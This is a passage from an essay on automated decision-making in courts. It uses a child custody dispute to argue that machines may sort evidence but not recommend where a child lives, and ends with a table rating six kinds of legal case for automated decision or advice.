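Suppose two parents separate and each wants their six-year-old daughter to live with them. The father says the mother drinks, and the mother says he frightens the child. A court has to decide what is best for the girl, and nobody will ever know how she would have fared in the other home. A model could predict some things, such as her school attendance, but it could not establish how much attendance matters compared with living near her grandmother.

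Because of the parents' accusations, the facts depend on whom to believe, so a judge needs to hear both parents. The girl's wishes matter too, and learning them takes someone who can notice when she is repeating what a parent told her to say. A chatbot might be good at putting a child at ease, and some children may talk to it more freely than to a stranger in an office, but the court would still have to judge what the girl's answers meant.

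Mistakes in early custody orders tend to become harder to correct over time, even though a court can change the orders when circumstances change. For example, a girl who has lived with her father for a year has a school and friends nearby, and a second judge may reasonably hesitate to move her again even if the first ruling was wrong.

The highest acceptable mode is therefore advice, and only on limited questions. A machine can put 3,000 text messages between the parents in date order, find the ones that mention drinking and work out child support where the law gives a formula. It should not recommend where the girl should live. There is no test for whether such a recommendation is right, so the judge could not know how much weight to give it.

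Parents can already agree on almost any arrangement without a judge, so they could object to being forbidden to agree on a machine's. They are partly right. They should be free to ask a machine for a proposed schedule and adopt it if both still like it after reading it, because either parent can still say that the plan will not work for their daughter. But if they bind themselves in advance to whatever the machine decides, neither can protect her from a bad answer, and she has not agreed to be bound by it.

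Insisting on a judge also delays the decision. A six-year-old may spend six months, a twelfth of her life, moving between the homes of parents in conflict. Sorting the documents by machine might shorten the wait, and a judge can make a temporary order in the meantime. If the court has too few judges, these measures will not fully solve the problem, but appointing more judges would.

### The six verdicts side by side

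In the table, (E) marks an entry that rests mainly on published data or on legal texts and official rules. The other entries, including everything under ethicality and permitted mode, are matters of judgment. The evidence is fullest for pretrial release, though much of it comes from a few American jurisdictions. It is thinnest for damages, where nobody has yet published tests of the kind of system Vos proposes.

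| Class | Accuracy | Fairness | Correctability | Ethicality | Permitted mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed payment orders and fixed penalties | Forms are easy to check; German courts do not test the debt itself (E) | Hard on people who cannot deal with official letters | European payment orders lapse on a simple objection (E); little protection if the notice goes astray | Few objections if a statute sets the procedure | Decide, with appeal to a human |
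| Documents-only contract disputes | Published figures cover time and cost, not correctness (E) | Parties check the summaries (E); past awards may favour one side | Only clerical and similar errors after the award (E) | Good if both businesses freely agree | Decide finally, with informed consent after the dispute arises; otherwise draft |
| Personal injury damages | Good for fixed tariffs; unproven elsewhere | Past awards may embed bias | Good if a judge will value the claim afresh | Harder to accept as the injury grows more serious | Decide with appeal for minor injuries, after testing; draft for serious ones |
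| Pretrial release | Moderate, with no outcomes for jailed defendants (E) | Error rates can differ between groups (E) | Often too slow for someone in jail (E) | Liberty at stake before any conviction | Advise on detention; release automatically only under fixed legal rules |
| Sentencing | No outcome defines the right sentence | Judges differ widely (E); a machine would be more consistent | An appeal may come after much of the sentence | Calls for moral judgment, mercy and someone to answer for the punishment | Advise |
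| Child custody | Nobody sees the child's life in the other home | Depends on hearing both parents and the child | Orders can change, but an early mistake tends to last | The child cannot consent | Advise, but not on where the child should live |
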